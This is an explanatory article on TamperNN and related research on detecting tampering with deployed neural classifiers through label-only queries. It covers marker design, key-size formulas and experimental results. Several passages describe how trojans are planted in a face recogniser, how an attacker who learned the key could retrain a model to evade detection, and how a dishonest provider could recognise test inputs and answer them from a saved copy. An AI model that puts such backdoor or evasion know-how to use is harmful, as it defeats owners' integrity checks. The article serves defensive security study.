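# TamperNN: detecting changes to a deployed neural network through queries alone

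## The problem: checking a model you can only query

*TamperNN* (2019) is a computer security paper about how the maker of an image classifier can tell whether someone has altered it after deployment. Its authors are Erwan Le Merrer of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, in Rennes, and Gilles Trédan of LAAS, a laboratory of the French research agency CNRS in Toulouse. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 1 March 2019 and revised it that September. It appeared at ISSRE, a software reliability conference held in Berlin from 28 to 31 October 2019. The proceedings from IEEE (2019), the engineering association behind the conference, list it in the security session.

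Le Merrer and Trédan consider neural networks that run inside devices, from personal assistants to self-driving cars, and networks that sit behind online prediction services. In both cases the maker can send the model an input and read the answer, but cannot inspect the model itself. They propose that, before deployment, the maker choose a small set of inputs, record the label the original model gives each one, and keep the list secret. The maker later sends the same inputs to the deployed copy, and if any label differs, the model has changed. The inputs are called *markers* and are chosen because their labels are likely to flip if the model is altered. The whole secret list is the *key*.

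TamperNN claims to introduce the problem, which isn't quite right. Seven months earlier, He, Zhang and Lee (2018), three researchers at Princeton, proposed in *VerIDeep* to check a network in the cloud by sending it a few specially made images. They reported detection rates above 99.5% with fewer than ten images, even when the service returned only its top label. In the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2019, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, they claim to be the first to verify a model's integrity through designed queries. The dates support their claim over TamperNN's. TamperNN differs in how it makes the inputs and in who it assumes might have tampered with the model.

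### What a small change of weights does

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a person's name or a type of road sign. The classifiers here are neural networks, which compute the label in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces a probability for every label, and the classifier returns the most probable one. Training adjusts the weights until the model labels most of a large set of examples correctly. The weights then stay fixed and determine which label the model returns for any input.

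A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label. The regions meet at the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two or more labels tie for the highest probability. To illustrate tampering, Le Merrer and Trédan use a toy classifier that assigns each point one of two colours. A slight change to the weights moves the boundary, and only the points between the old boundary and the new one change colour.

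Suppose a classifier has two weights, a and b, and colours the point (x, y) blue when ax + by is above zero and orange otherwise. With a = 1 and b = −1, the boundary is the line y = x. Changing a from 1 to 1.1 tilts the boundary to y = 1.1x. The point (2, 2.1) used to score 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, which is orange, and now scores 2.2 − 2.1 = +0.1, which is blue. The point (2, 5) goes from −3 to −2.8 and stays orange. A real image classifier has millions of weights, and its boundary curves through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. A modest change to its weights still leaves most inputs with the same label and flips some of those near the boundary.

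This makes a careful alteration hard to notice for anyone who tests the model on ordinary inputs. It also suggests where to look instead.

### The face recogniser with a hidden trigger

The paper's motivating case is a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) planted one in VGG-Face, a public face recognition network with 38 layers and about 15 million neurons (the units that make up the layers). They did it without the original training photographs.

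The attack starts from a small patch of the image, in this case one shaped like a company logo. Liu and colleagues looked for a neuron inside the network that responds readily to pixels in that patch, and tuned the pixels until the neuron's value was very high. The tuned patch is the trigger. To get retraining data, they worked backwards from each person's output label to an artificial image that the network assigned to that person with high confidence. They used each artificial image twice in retraining, once plain with its proper label and once with the trigger stamped on it and the label of one chosen target person. Retraining on these pairs strengthened the path from the selected neuron to the target's label and weakened other weights to compensate, so that the network would still label plain faces correctly. On a laptop, making the artificial images took about 5,000 minutes and retraining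 took 218.

The result was a network that assigned to the target 95.5% of stamped images from its own dataset and every stamped photograph of people it had never seen. An intruder wearing the right mark could pass as someone else. On unstamped test images, the network performed almost as well as before. *TamperNN* gives its loss of accuracy as 2.35% in the main text and 2.60% in a footnote. The footnote is correct for this model, a face recogniser whose accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 78.0% to 75.4%, in the attack paper. The 2.35% is that paper's average over the several networks that Liu and colleagues attacked. The difference matters little, because the attacker can do better still. With a trigger that covered 10% of the image instead of 7%, the measured loss was zero, and the network assigned every stamped image to the target.

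So an owner who reruns the usual accuracy test may see a small dip or nothing at all. Comparing the two models' labels image by image is a better test than comparing their accuracy scores, because labels that became correct can offset labels that became wrong in the score. But most ordinary images will still get the same label from both models, and the owner may have to pay for each query. He and colleagues reject testing with ordinary images for this reason, saying it may work but only with a great many queries. Liu and colleagues mention in passing a finding that a defender can use, which is that "borderline cases" caused most of the accuracy losses they saw, as the toy picture predicts.

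### Why not compare hashes?

The standard way to check that a software file is intact is to compare hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file gives, for all practical purposes, a different string. The maker publishes or stores the hash of the original, and anyone with a copy can compute its hash and see whether the two match. Doing this with the file of weights would catch the trojan above and every other alteration, without any specially chosen inputs. An owner who can read the weights of the deployed classifier should use this method and doesn't need TamperNN.

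Often the owner can't hash the deployed model directly. A device that has been sold may offer no way to read the network in its memory from outside, and a network behind an online interface returns only labels. The owner could ask the device or service to report the hash, but would then have to trust the report. Whoever controls the machine can store the original model's hash and send it back whatever the machine is running. He et al. point out that a dishonest cloud company could even return the customer's original file intact while serving answers from a different model, so checking the file doesn't verify the model that produces the answers.

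Queries avoid this problem because they test the model's answers directly, but they reveal much less than a hash does. A hash covers every weight, whereas each query gives the owner only one label from a short list.

### The problem in symbols

An input x is a list of d numbers (for an image, its pixel values), and C is the set of labels. The original model M is a function that assigns each x a label M(x) in C. M′ is the deployed copy, which may differ from M. Le Merrer and Trédan call the party that runs the check the challenger. The challenger has strict black-box access to M′, meaning it can submit x and read only the label M′(x), not the probabilities behind it or the model's weights.

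Under those conditions, a challenger can distinguish two models exactly when M(x) ≠ M′(x) for at least one input x, even if their weights differ. In the two-weight example, doubling both a and b doubles every score but changes no colour, so a challenger who reads labels would never find the change that a hash would detect. This matters little to an owner worried about trojans, since a change that never affects a label can do no harm through the labels.

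The definition ranges over all possible inputs, which nobody can try. A greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades already allows 256⁷⁸⁴ of them. The challenger therefore works with a finite set S and measures how far the two models differ on it. Written as a count, the difference is

D(M, M′; S) = the number of inputs x in S for which M(x) ≠ M′(x).

If D is above zero for some set S, the models are distinguishable. If D is zero, the models may be identical, or S may not contain any inputs on which they disagree.

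A deployed model is stable over a period if it always gives the same input the same label. Tampering that shows up in the labels breaks this stability between deployment and the check. To detect tampering, the challenger records the label M(x) for every x in S before deployment. Later, it can query M′ and read the labels. The challenger must determine whether M′ still behaves as M did, using a small S.

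One changed label is enough to show that the model has been altered. The challenger doesn't need to estimate an error rate or set a threshold, because an unaltered model always gives the same label for the same input. If no labels change, tampering is less likely but still possible. How much less likely depends on how well the challenger chose its markers, and most of the paper is about how to choose them.

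A positive result is certain only if an intact model always gives the same answers to the same queries. Randomness in the classifier's answers would break this assumption, and so would a routine update. A company that updates its own model has to record a new set of labels, or its next check will flag the update as tampering.

### Who checks whom

In *TamperNN*, the challenger is the company that created and deployed the model. It has the original, including the weights, and can study it for as long as it likes before release. After release, it can only query the deployed copy and see the labels it returns. The attacker is a third party who gains access to the deployed copy and changes its weights. The challenger doesn't know in advance what the change will be, which could be a trojan or something cruder. The problem excludes attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The best-known of these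 use images with slight, deliberate distortions to fool an intact classifier.

The scheme works only if the key stays secret. An attacker who knew the markers could retrain the altered model to give them their old labels, and the challenger would not detect the change.

Le Merrer and Trédan count a change as tampering only if it is made by someone other than "the creator or the operator" of the model. They therefore assume that the operator, the party that runs the deployed model, is on the challenger's side, even when it is a different company. If the operator compresses the model to save memory or retrains it on new data, the labels may well change and the test detect it, but this would not be tampering in their sense.

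Other work from the same period was more suspicious of the cloud company. In VerIDeep, He and colleagues listed three ways for a model in the cloud to go wrong: an attacker intercepts it on the way there, an attacker breaks into the storage, or the cloud company swaps it for something cheaper. The company has an obvious motive for the swap, which is to save money. They cite a compression method that made one well-known image classifier 49 times smaller with a 0.33% loss of accuracy, which few customers would notice. Later, in *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) designed a scheme for cases where the provider (the party that runs a model and answers other people's queries to it) is dishonest, and described earlier checks as relying on trust in that party. That description fits TamperNN well but is unfair to VerIDeep, which had named the cloud company as a possible cheat and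 had tried to make its test images look ordinary for that reason.

TamperNN compares the deployed model with its creator's own record of the model at deployment. It doesn't involve a regulator or any other outside body that certifies the model. The problem is different if an authority certifies a model and the provider later replaces it without telling anyone. The person who wants to check may never have held the weights, and the suspect is now the operator, whom the 2019 paper exempts from suspicion. The operator also receives every test query and decides what to send back. Using TamperNN against such a provider goes beyond the paper, and the 2019 results don't automatically carry over.

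Le Merrer and Trédan have since moved in that direction. Le Merrer now describes his research as auditing black-box algorithms, including what an auditor can and cannot establish. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which he and Trédan co-wrote, presents a later method for language model services. The method is designed for an ordinary user who has no access to the weights at any stage.

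## How the test inputs are made, and how many are needed

The challenger does most of its work before the model ships. It picks one of the four algorithms in *TamperNN* and runs it with a chosen key size s to generate s markers. It stores each marker with the label the model gives it, even if that label is wrong. If the model reads a handwritten 3 as an 8, the challenger stores an 8, because the test is meant to detect changes in the model's behaviour, not mistakes.

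To check the deployed copy, the challenger sends the markers one at a time and can stop at the first mismatch. If an alteration flips half of all markers, the challenger needs about two queries on average to catch it. A clean result always requires sending all s markers.

The challenger has to keep the markers secret, but the algorithm can be public. He et al. tested this for their own scheme on a traffic sign classifier that an attacker had altered to misread stop signs. The attacker knew the method, made its own test images from the intact model, and retrained the altered model on them to escape detection. The retraining moved the model even further from the original, so the owner's chance of missing the alteration with a single test image fell from 12.3% to 4.8%. But this attacker never saw the owner's images, whereas each full check sends the whole key through the device or service. A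 cautious owner could therefore prepare several keys and use each one once.

### Four ways to choose a marker

SM, the baseline, draws s images at random from the test set, so the challenger needs only a supply of ordinary images. The labels of these markers change as often as those of ordinary images, which may be very rarely for a carefully designed trojan.

GRID needs even less information, only the size of the image. It sets every pixel at random to black or white, and the result looks like television static. The classifier still has to give it a label. Training fixes the boundary fairly firmly around real images but doesn't directly constrain how the model labels static, so an attacker who retrains the model to keep its labels on ordinary images has no particular reason to preserve its labels on static. Such inputs are easy to spot, so He and colleagues, who suspected the cloud company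 itself, ruled them out. TamperNN can use them because it trusts the operator.

WGHT and BADV both look for inputs near the decision boundary, and both need the original model's weights. WGHT starts by recording the model's labels for a pool of test images. It then copies the model, shifts every weight in the copy by a random amount of at most ε in either direction, and keeps the images that the copy labels differently. The random shift stands in for an attack that the challenger can't predict. If a small random shift changes an image's label, that label depends on fine details of the weights, so there is a fair chance that a deliberate change will alter it too. This isn't guaranteed, because a trojan doesn't shift weights at random.

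The printed pseudocode for WGHT has two errors. It adds an image's label to the key, where the text requires the image itself. It also examines only s images, so it returns a full key only if all of them flip. A working version has to store the image and keep going through the pool until it has s markers.

BADV moves images to the boundary instead of searching for ones that are already there. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a quick way to fool a classifier. From an image x with correct label y, the method computes

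x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J is the cost that training tries to reduce, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per pixel and shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the cost. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction hurts the model most. (In WGHT, ε limits a change to the weights. Here it is a change to the pixels.)

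Small changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a single weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the sum changes by 3.9, although each pixel moves by only a tenth of its range. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

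An attacker usually wants a fairly large ε, to push the image well inside the wrong region. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits. *TamperNN* gives 97.5% for this setting, which doesn't match the original paper. BADV needs the smallest ε that still moves enough images across the boundary.

The two-weight classifier from the previous section shows why. It colours a point blue when x − y is above zero. The point (3, 2.5) scores 0.5 and is blue. The method moves x down and y up by ε each, so any ε above 0.25 makes the point orange. With ε = 0.3 it lands at (2.7, 2.8) and scores −0.1, and with ε = 1 it lands at (2, 3.5) and scores −1.5. Suppose an attacker raises the first weight from 1 to 1.1. The point made with ε = 0.3 now scores 2.97 − 2.8 = 0.17 and turns blue again, which reveals the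 change, while the point made with ε = 1 scores −1.3 and stays orange.

A marker just beyond the boundary can detect movement in only one direction. In the example, if the attacker lowers the weight to 0.9 instead, the boundary moves away from the nearer point, which stays orange. A large key partly makes up for this, because some markers will have crossed from 3 to 8 and others from 8 to 3. A later design, *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024), deals with the problem directly by making markers in pairs, one on each side of the boundary. In the example, the partner (2.8, 2.7) starts out blue and turns orange when the weight drops to 0.9. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (2024) instead places its inputs where the boundaries between several labels meet.

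### Sensitive samples

He and colleagues ask a slightly different question from BADV. They look for the input whose output responds most strongly to a change in the weights, wherever that input lies. Let f(W, x) be the list of probabilities that the model computes from weights W and input x. If someone changes the weights by a small unknown amount ΔW, the i-th probability changes by approximately

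(∂fᵢ/∂W)ᵀ ΔW.

The owner doesn't know ΔW but can compute the gradient ∂fᵢ/∂W from the original model. He and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity of an input as the sum over all outputs of the squared length of this gradient:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖².

S is different from TamperNN's sensitivity, which is the probability that a whole key detects an alteration. Each test input starts as a natural image, whose pixels are adjusted step by step to increase S while each pixel stays within the valid range and the whole image stays close to the original. A long gradient doesn't guarantee a large response, since the attacker's change could be nearly perpendicular to it, but maximising its length is reasonable when the attack is unknown.

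In its experiments, TamperNN counted only the last layer's weights in W, on the grounds that every known attack had to change that layer. Each image took 3.2 seconds to make.

Maximising sensitivity pulls an image towards the decision boundary, much as the boundary methods do. In a two-label model whose last layer turns its inputs z into a probability q for one label using the standard logistic function, the gradient of q with respect to that layer's weights is q(1 − q)z. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 on the boundary, where q = 0.5, and only about 0.01 where the model is 99% sure. But maximising sensitivity also favours a large z, and it targets changes in the probabilities, which may be too small to change the label, whereas BADV targets the label itself. *SDBF* (Bai et al., 2025), a more recent method for services that return only labels, also starts from the decision boundary and reports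 that boundary methods detect tampering clearly better than gradient-based ones.

He et al. also noticed that a single image may not reveal changes to part of the network. If a neuron outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights leading out of it don't affect the answer. The researchers therefore generate 500 images and build the key by repeatedly adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

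He and colleagues stated the problem first, but TamperNN doesn't cite them, and Le Merrer and Trédan may not have known of the work. They can fairly claim a different set of algorithms, two of which, GRID and SM, need no access to the weights.

### The same boundary, used for the opposite purpose

Le Merrer and Trédan came to this problem from watermarking, where the owner of a model wants to recognise a stolen copy. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, also use the fast gradient sign method to make inputs near the boundary. These inputs form a key. The model mislabels half of them after the method has altered them, and its labels for the other half don't change. They then retrain the model briefly until it labels the whole key correctly. This changes the boundary near the key in a way that an unrelated model is unlikely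 to share. To test a suspect online service, the owner sends it the key and counts the wrong answers.

A thief will probably compress or retrain the model, so these labels have to survive the changes that TamperNN is meant to detect, and many do. In one network for handwritten digits, Le Merrer and colleagues set the smallest 75% of the weights to zero, and on average fewer than 4 of the 100 key labels changed. Inputs that stable would make poor markers for TamperNN. A recurrent network was much more fragile and lost about 60 when they removed half its weights.

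The preferred ε is also different for watermarking. At 0.025 and 0.1, some networks that had never carried the watermark matched the key well enough to look stolen, and the problem disappeared only at 0.5. Watermarking also needs a tolerance for errors, which Le Merrer and colleagues set by assuming that an unrelated model would match each key label with probability one half. With 100 inputs, fewer than 42 mismatches count as evidence of a copy.

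### When an intact model could raise an alarm

TamperNN treats even one mismatched label as evidence of tampering, because an intact model should repeat every recorded label. This holds for any key size and any method of choosing the markers. He et al. make the same argument and saw no false alarms in any of their experiments.

The argument accounts for the weights but not for the processor that runs the network. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) ran identical image classifiers on different processors, which round intermediate results slightly differently. Each processor gave consistent results, but the researchers found images that got different labels on different processors. One picture of clothing was labelled a shirt on a recent AMD chip and a coat on two older Intel designs, with the probabilities about 0.0001 percentage points away from 50%.

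So a company that moved its intact model to new hardware could, in principle, trigger a false alarm. The risk is probably small for BADV, which takes one step of fixed size, whereas Schlögl and colleagues typically needed a few hundred ever smaller steps to get an image that close to the boundary. Still, the risk limits how close to the boundary a marker should be. A challenger can avoid most of these false alarms by discarding any marker for which the original model's top two probabilities are almost tied.

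### How many markers

A clean result is weaker evidence than an alarm, and the key size determines how much weaker. Suppose an alteration flips a share p of all the markers that an algorithm could produce. TamperNN calls p the triggering ratio. A marker drawn at random keeps its label with probability 1 − p. If the markers behave independently, all s of them keep their labels with probability (1 − p)ˢ, and the challenger misses the alteration. The sensitivity, meaning the probability that at least one marker flips, is therefore

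c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

To reach a given sensitivity, the challenger needs (1 − p)ˢ to be at most 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives the smallest key size, which is

s = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

For a sensitivity of 99%, this gives:

| Triggering ratio p | Markers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 459 |

*TamperNN* rounds down to get 6 markers for p = 0.5 and 458 for p = 0.01, so both numbers fall just short of the target. Six markers give 98.4%, and 458 come much closer. For small p, the number needed is roughly 4.6 divided by p, so if markers flip ten times as often, the key can be about a tenth as long.

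The formula assumes independence, which holds well when the challenger draws fresh markers at random from a large pool. He and colleagues tried to detect a compressed model with randomly drawn ordinary images, as SM does. They needed 126 images to bring the miss rate down to 1%, 189 for 0.1% and 252 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction required 63 more images, as the formula predicts for a triggering ratio of about 3.6%.

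Once the challenger has chosen its key of markers and the attacker has made a particular change, the test's outcome is fixed, because either some marker flips or none does. A sensitivity of 99% means that 99 out of 100 randomly drawn keys would catch this change. If the challenger's key misses it, repeating the test with the same key will never help, but a new random key would have a 99% chance of catching it.

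Markers can also be too similar. In the extreme case, half of all possible attacks flip every marker in the key and the other half flip none. Each marker then has a one in two chance of flipping under a random attack, so the formula gives a 99% chance of detection with seven markers, but the actual chance is 50% however many markers the key contains.

Inputs chosen to complement one another can miss fewer changes than the same number of independent inputs. Against the compressed model, a single sensitive sample from He and colleagues missed the change 48.9% of the time. Two independent samples of that quality would both miss it 23.9% of the time, but two chosen to cover different neurons missed it only 15.6% of the time. The exact figures may be unreliable, since the paper's tables disagree on whether a miss rate of 1% takes five samples or eight. Bai et al. similarly spread their inputs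 along the decision boundary. TamperNN's algorithms choose each marker without regard to the others, so a key's markers could cluster in one part of the boundary.

The challenger also has to estimate p before it knows what the attacker will do, and if the estimate is too high, the key will have too few markers. A key of seven markers, sized for p = 0.5, would detect an alteration that flips 1% of markers only about 7% of the time. The only way to get a realistic estimate is to tamper with copies of the model and count how many markers flip.

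## What the experiments found, and what the test misses

Le Merrer and Trédan ran their main experiment on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 set aside for testing. They used three small networks. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) connects each neuron to every neuron in the next layer, and the CNN (convolutional network) slides small filters across the image. The IRNN is a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence and applies the same weights at every step.

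The researchers altered the networks in four ways. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Flooring sets every weight below a threshold to zero. Fine-tuning continues the training, and watermarking adds a hidden mark of ownership. They used 100 markers in each key and repeated the measurements ten times.

The alterations rarely changed the labels of the ordinary test images in the SM baseline, whose triggering ratio stayed below 0.02 for every network and every alteration. This also limits how much accuracy the networks can have lost. A network can only start misclassifying an image by giving it a different label, so the loss of accuracy is at most the share of test images whose labels change, which is roughly two percentage points or less in every case.

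The chosen markers did much better. The table lists the main ratios from *TamperNN*, including two from a separate trojan test, and the number of markers the key-size formula requires for each ratio to give a 99% chance of detection.

| Algorithm | Alteration | Triggering ratio | Markers for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADV | watermarking, IRNN | 0.86 | 3 |
| BADV | flooring, IRNN | 0.791 | 3 |
| WGHT | fine-tuning, MLP | about 0.5 | 7 |
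| GRID | trojan | about 0.456 | 8 |
| WGHT | flooring, MLP | 0.385 | 10 |
| SM | trojan | about 0.052 | 87 |
| SM | the other four alterations | below 0.02 | at least 228 |

### Why some ratios exceed one half

If a marker lies exactly on the boundary between two labels, and an alteration is equally likely to move the boundary either way, the marker keeps its label half the time. The best average ratio for markers between two labels is then 0.5, and markers further from the boundary will do worse. WGHT reached about 0.5 when the MLP was fine-tuned, so there was little room for improvement.

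BADV's two ratios on the IRNN are far above one half, so those alterations probably moved the boundary mostly in one direction relative to the markers. A plausible reason is that BADV computes its pattern of pixel changes from the original weights. When the weights change, the pattern fits them less well, and the network tends to give the image its correct label again.

Watermarking may have had a more direct effect. The watermark in this experiment may have been the 2017 one by Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, which uses the same gradient method as BADV. If so, the retraining would have corrected many of BADV's markers as well, and the 0.86 would be a poor guide to other alterations.

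WGHT did worst on the IRNN, probably because that recurrent network reuses its weights. An error in a weight enters the calculation at every step and can grow. WGHT's small random shift to the weights may change the labels of images far from the boundary, so a changed label is weak evidence that an image is a good marker. BADV avoids this problem because it adjusts only the image.

### Trojans and larger networks

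In the trojan test, Le Merrer and Trédan compared random black-and-white static (GRID) with ordinary images (SM) on one small network. The trojan changed the labels of about 45.6% of the static images and 5.2% of the ordinary ones. With ten markers, the chance of catching the trojan is 1 − 0.544¹⁰, or about 99.8%, for GRID and 1 − 0.948¹⁰, or about 41%, for SM.

This is a strong result for an algorithm that needs no access to the weights, but the trojan was fairly crude. It changed the labels of about one ordinary image in twenty, more than any of the other four alterations did. One version of Liu and colleagues' trojan caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the face recogniser. A trojan that subtle might also affect fewer static images, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

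Le Merrer and Trédan then tested five much larger image classifiers (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121) on photographs of faces. They altered these networks by flooring and chose the markers with WGHT. These markers changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary images, so the key can be up to about 15 times shorter, but it could still be long. If an alteration changes the label of one ordinary image in a thousand, a 15-fold improvement reduces the number of markers needed for a 99% chance of detection from 4,603 to 305.

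The experiments leave large gaps. They altered the large networks only by flooring, not by adding a trojan, and they did not test BADV or WGHT against a trojan in any network. They also included no attacker who knew about the test and tried to evade it.

Later work fills some of these gaps, though with different algorithms. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) made 270 altered models, 45 for each of six kinds of alteration, using three network designs and three image datasets harder than MNIST. For the backdoor (or trojan), they stamped a checkerboard on 10% of the training images and retrained the whole network, allowing it to lose at most three points of accuracy on normal images. They counted how often labels changed for ordinary images and for five published kinds of test input. The table below shows three of the five. "Sensitive samples" are the inputs of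 He and colleagues, the two-label inputs come from PublicCheck, and the ten-label inputs come from *SDBF*, which searches for inputs where ten labels are nearly tied.

| Alteration | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | Two-label boundary | Ten-label boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.24% | 0.01% | 2.46% | 21.36% |
| Redirecting one image | 0.86% | 18.88% | 5.61% | 18.95% |
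| Backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 49.76% | 79.42% |
| Flipping up to five bits | 2.33% | 0.03% | 25.74% | 48.01% |
| Quantization | 21.09% | 18.76% | 51.72% | 66.39% |
| Removing small weights | 11.61% | 9.68% | 40.84% | 62.04% |

These results support the idea behind BADV and WGHT. Of the inputs tested, those near a boundary between two labels are the most similar to TamperNN's markers, and half of them changed label after a backdoor was added to a full-sized network. An even larger share of inputs near ten labels changed. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting* (2024) explains why more labels help. If an alteration is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, an input's expected sensitivity increases with the number of labels that meet there. In the simplest case, where K labels are exactly tied and each is equally likely to be the output after the change, the recorded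 label stays the same with probability 1/K.

The sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images at detecting four of the six alterations. This is hard to reconcile with the detection rates above 99.5% that He and colleagues reported for keys of fewer than ten images. Hoque and colleagues adapted the released code and limited how much each image could change from its source, which may explain part of the difference.

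The ordinary images in this study changed label much more often than those in the MNIST experiment. Under quantization, about one in five did, and by the key-size formula 20 would be enough for a 99% chance of detection. MNIST is an easy dataset, and a good network classifies nearly every image in it with high confidence, so few ordinary images lie near a boundary. TamperNN's advantage over ordinary images was at least 40-fold for BADV against flooring on the IRNN, but an owner should probably expect a smaller advantage on a harder task. In the later study, the two-label inputs changed about four times as often as ordinary images on average.

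An attacker who expects the test is a more serious problem. Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can often recognise specially made test inputs and answer them using a saved copy of the original model.

### Two changes that the test missed

Le Merrer and Trédan also looked for the point where their test fails. They lowered the flooring threshold so that fewer and smaller weights were removed. At a threshold of 0.004, the network's accuracy changed but no marker did. At 0.003, the weights still differed from the original, but the accuracy stayed at 0.9849.

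In the first case, the markers missed a change that the accuracy test, which uses thousands of images, detected. Accuracy on a fixed set of images can change only if at least one image gets a different label, so the two networks were distinguishable and the key didn't contain the right inputs.

The second case is less clear, because equal accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are the same. An accuracy of 0.9849 on 10,000 test images means 9,849 right and 151 wrong. If the altered network corrected 20 of its old mistakes and made 20 new ones, 40 labels would change but its accuracy would stay the same. Up to 302 labels could change this way.

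Gains and losses often nearly balance in compressed language models, though this may seem unlikely since there are far more correct labels to lose than mistakes to fix. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared models before and after compression on standard question sets. Accuracy typically changed by no more than two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

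They traced this to the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. The gap tends to be narrower when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. When one 70-billion-parameter model was compressed to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on a broad knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers became right, which made up for most of the right answers lost. An MNIST network's 151 mistakes are probably also among its least certain labels, so the same thing could happen there on a smaller scale.

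### How small a change can labels reveal?

A marker's label changes only when the boundary moves past it, so a marker can't reveal changes below a certain size. In the two-weight example, the marker (2.7, 2.8) is orange as long as the first weight is below 2.8/2.7, or about 1.037. An attacker who raises the weight from 1 to 1.03 changes the classifier but not this marker's label. A marker closer to the boundary, at (2.74, 2.76), would turn blue at about 1.007 and reveal the change.

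Moving the markers closer to the boundary works only up to a point, because processors round differently, as Schlögl and colleagues found. Someone who sees only labels can't tell an alteration whose effect is smaller than these rounding differences from a change of hardware.

The alternative is to use more markers. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of first choices that changed was close to the average shift in the models' probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. If image classifiers behave similarly, an alteration half as large would flip about half as many labels, and the challenger would need about twice as many markers to catch it.

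If none of 100 independently drawn markers changes, the challenger can be 95% confident that the alteration flips less than about 3% of such markers. This may be good enough for an owner worried about a slightly compressed model, because a change that flips very few labels usually does little harm. It isn't good enough for trojans, which do their harm on a small set of inputs that the attacker chose.

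### Catching a trojan by its side effects

The owner doesn't know the trigger, so the markers almost never contain it. Suppose a trojan responds only when 16 particular pixels have the right black or white values. About one in 65,536 random GRID images would match. Unless the trojan in the experiment also responded to partial matches, the trigger can't explain why 45.6% of the static images changed label.

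Those labels changed because planting the trojan disturbed the rest of the network. Retraining adjusts weights that also help classify ordinary images and static, and the attacker has no reason to repair the damage to how the network classifies static. TamperNN detects this damage, so it can catch a trojan even if the owner doesn't know what the trojan does. For the same reason, the owner can't tell from a changed label whether the cause was a trojan or harmless compression.

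It also means that a trojan with fewer side effects is harder to catch, however dangerous it is. The "redirecting one image" row in the second table gives some idea of this. Hoque and colleagues changed the label of one chosen image while trying to preserve the others. Only 5.61% of the two-label boundary inputs reacted, about a ninth as many as for the backdoor. By the key-size formula, a challenger would need about 80 such inputs for a 99% chance of detection, compared with 7 for the backdoor. These figures are averages over 45 models, so some altered models would need longer keys.

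Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the attacker's secret key can feasibly use queries to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. No choice of markers helps against such a backdoor. Kaneko showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that the usual way of planting a backdoor, mislabelling some of the training data, can't give it this protection. But the proof assumes a defender who already has access to the altered model's weights and examples of the trigger, and TamperNN's challenger has neither.

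## From the owner's test to a check on service providers

An owner who tests its own classifier knows exactly what the deployed copy should be and trusts the company that runs it. A customer who rents a classifier over the internet has neither advantage. The provider can replace the model at any time, and the customer sees only the labels.

Providers do replace the models behind their services. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, sent the same twelve datasets to commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. The services classified sentiment, facial emotion or spoken commands. In 12 of 36 comparisons, accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it labelled more fours as fives.

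As with compressed models, accuracy understates the change. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset that tracks commercial services from 2020 to 2022, includes a Microsoft emotion classifier that changed about 3% of its labels on one set of faces while its accuracy hardly changed. The changes probably came from routine updates, but a customer who relied on the old labels would still want to know about them.

### Who holds the reference answers

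Like the owner, an outside auditor needs answers from the original, approved model. The auditor's access to that model determines which of the four algorithms in *TamperNN* it can use. An auditor that can query the model can run GRID or SM and record the labels. WGHT and BADV work from the original weights, so only an auditor that receives the model itself can use them.

GRID, which needs only query access, came second overall in the MNIST experiments, behind BADV, so this limited access is less of a handicap than it sounds. But a provider could easily spot GRID's queries, because they look like static.

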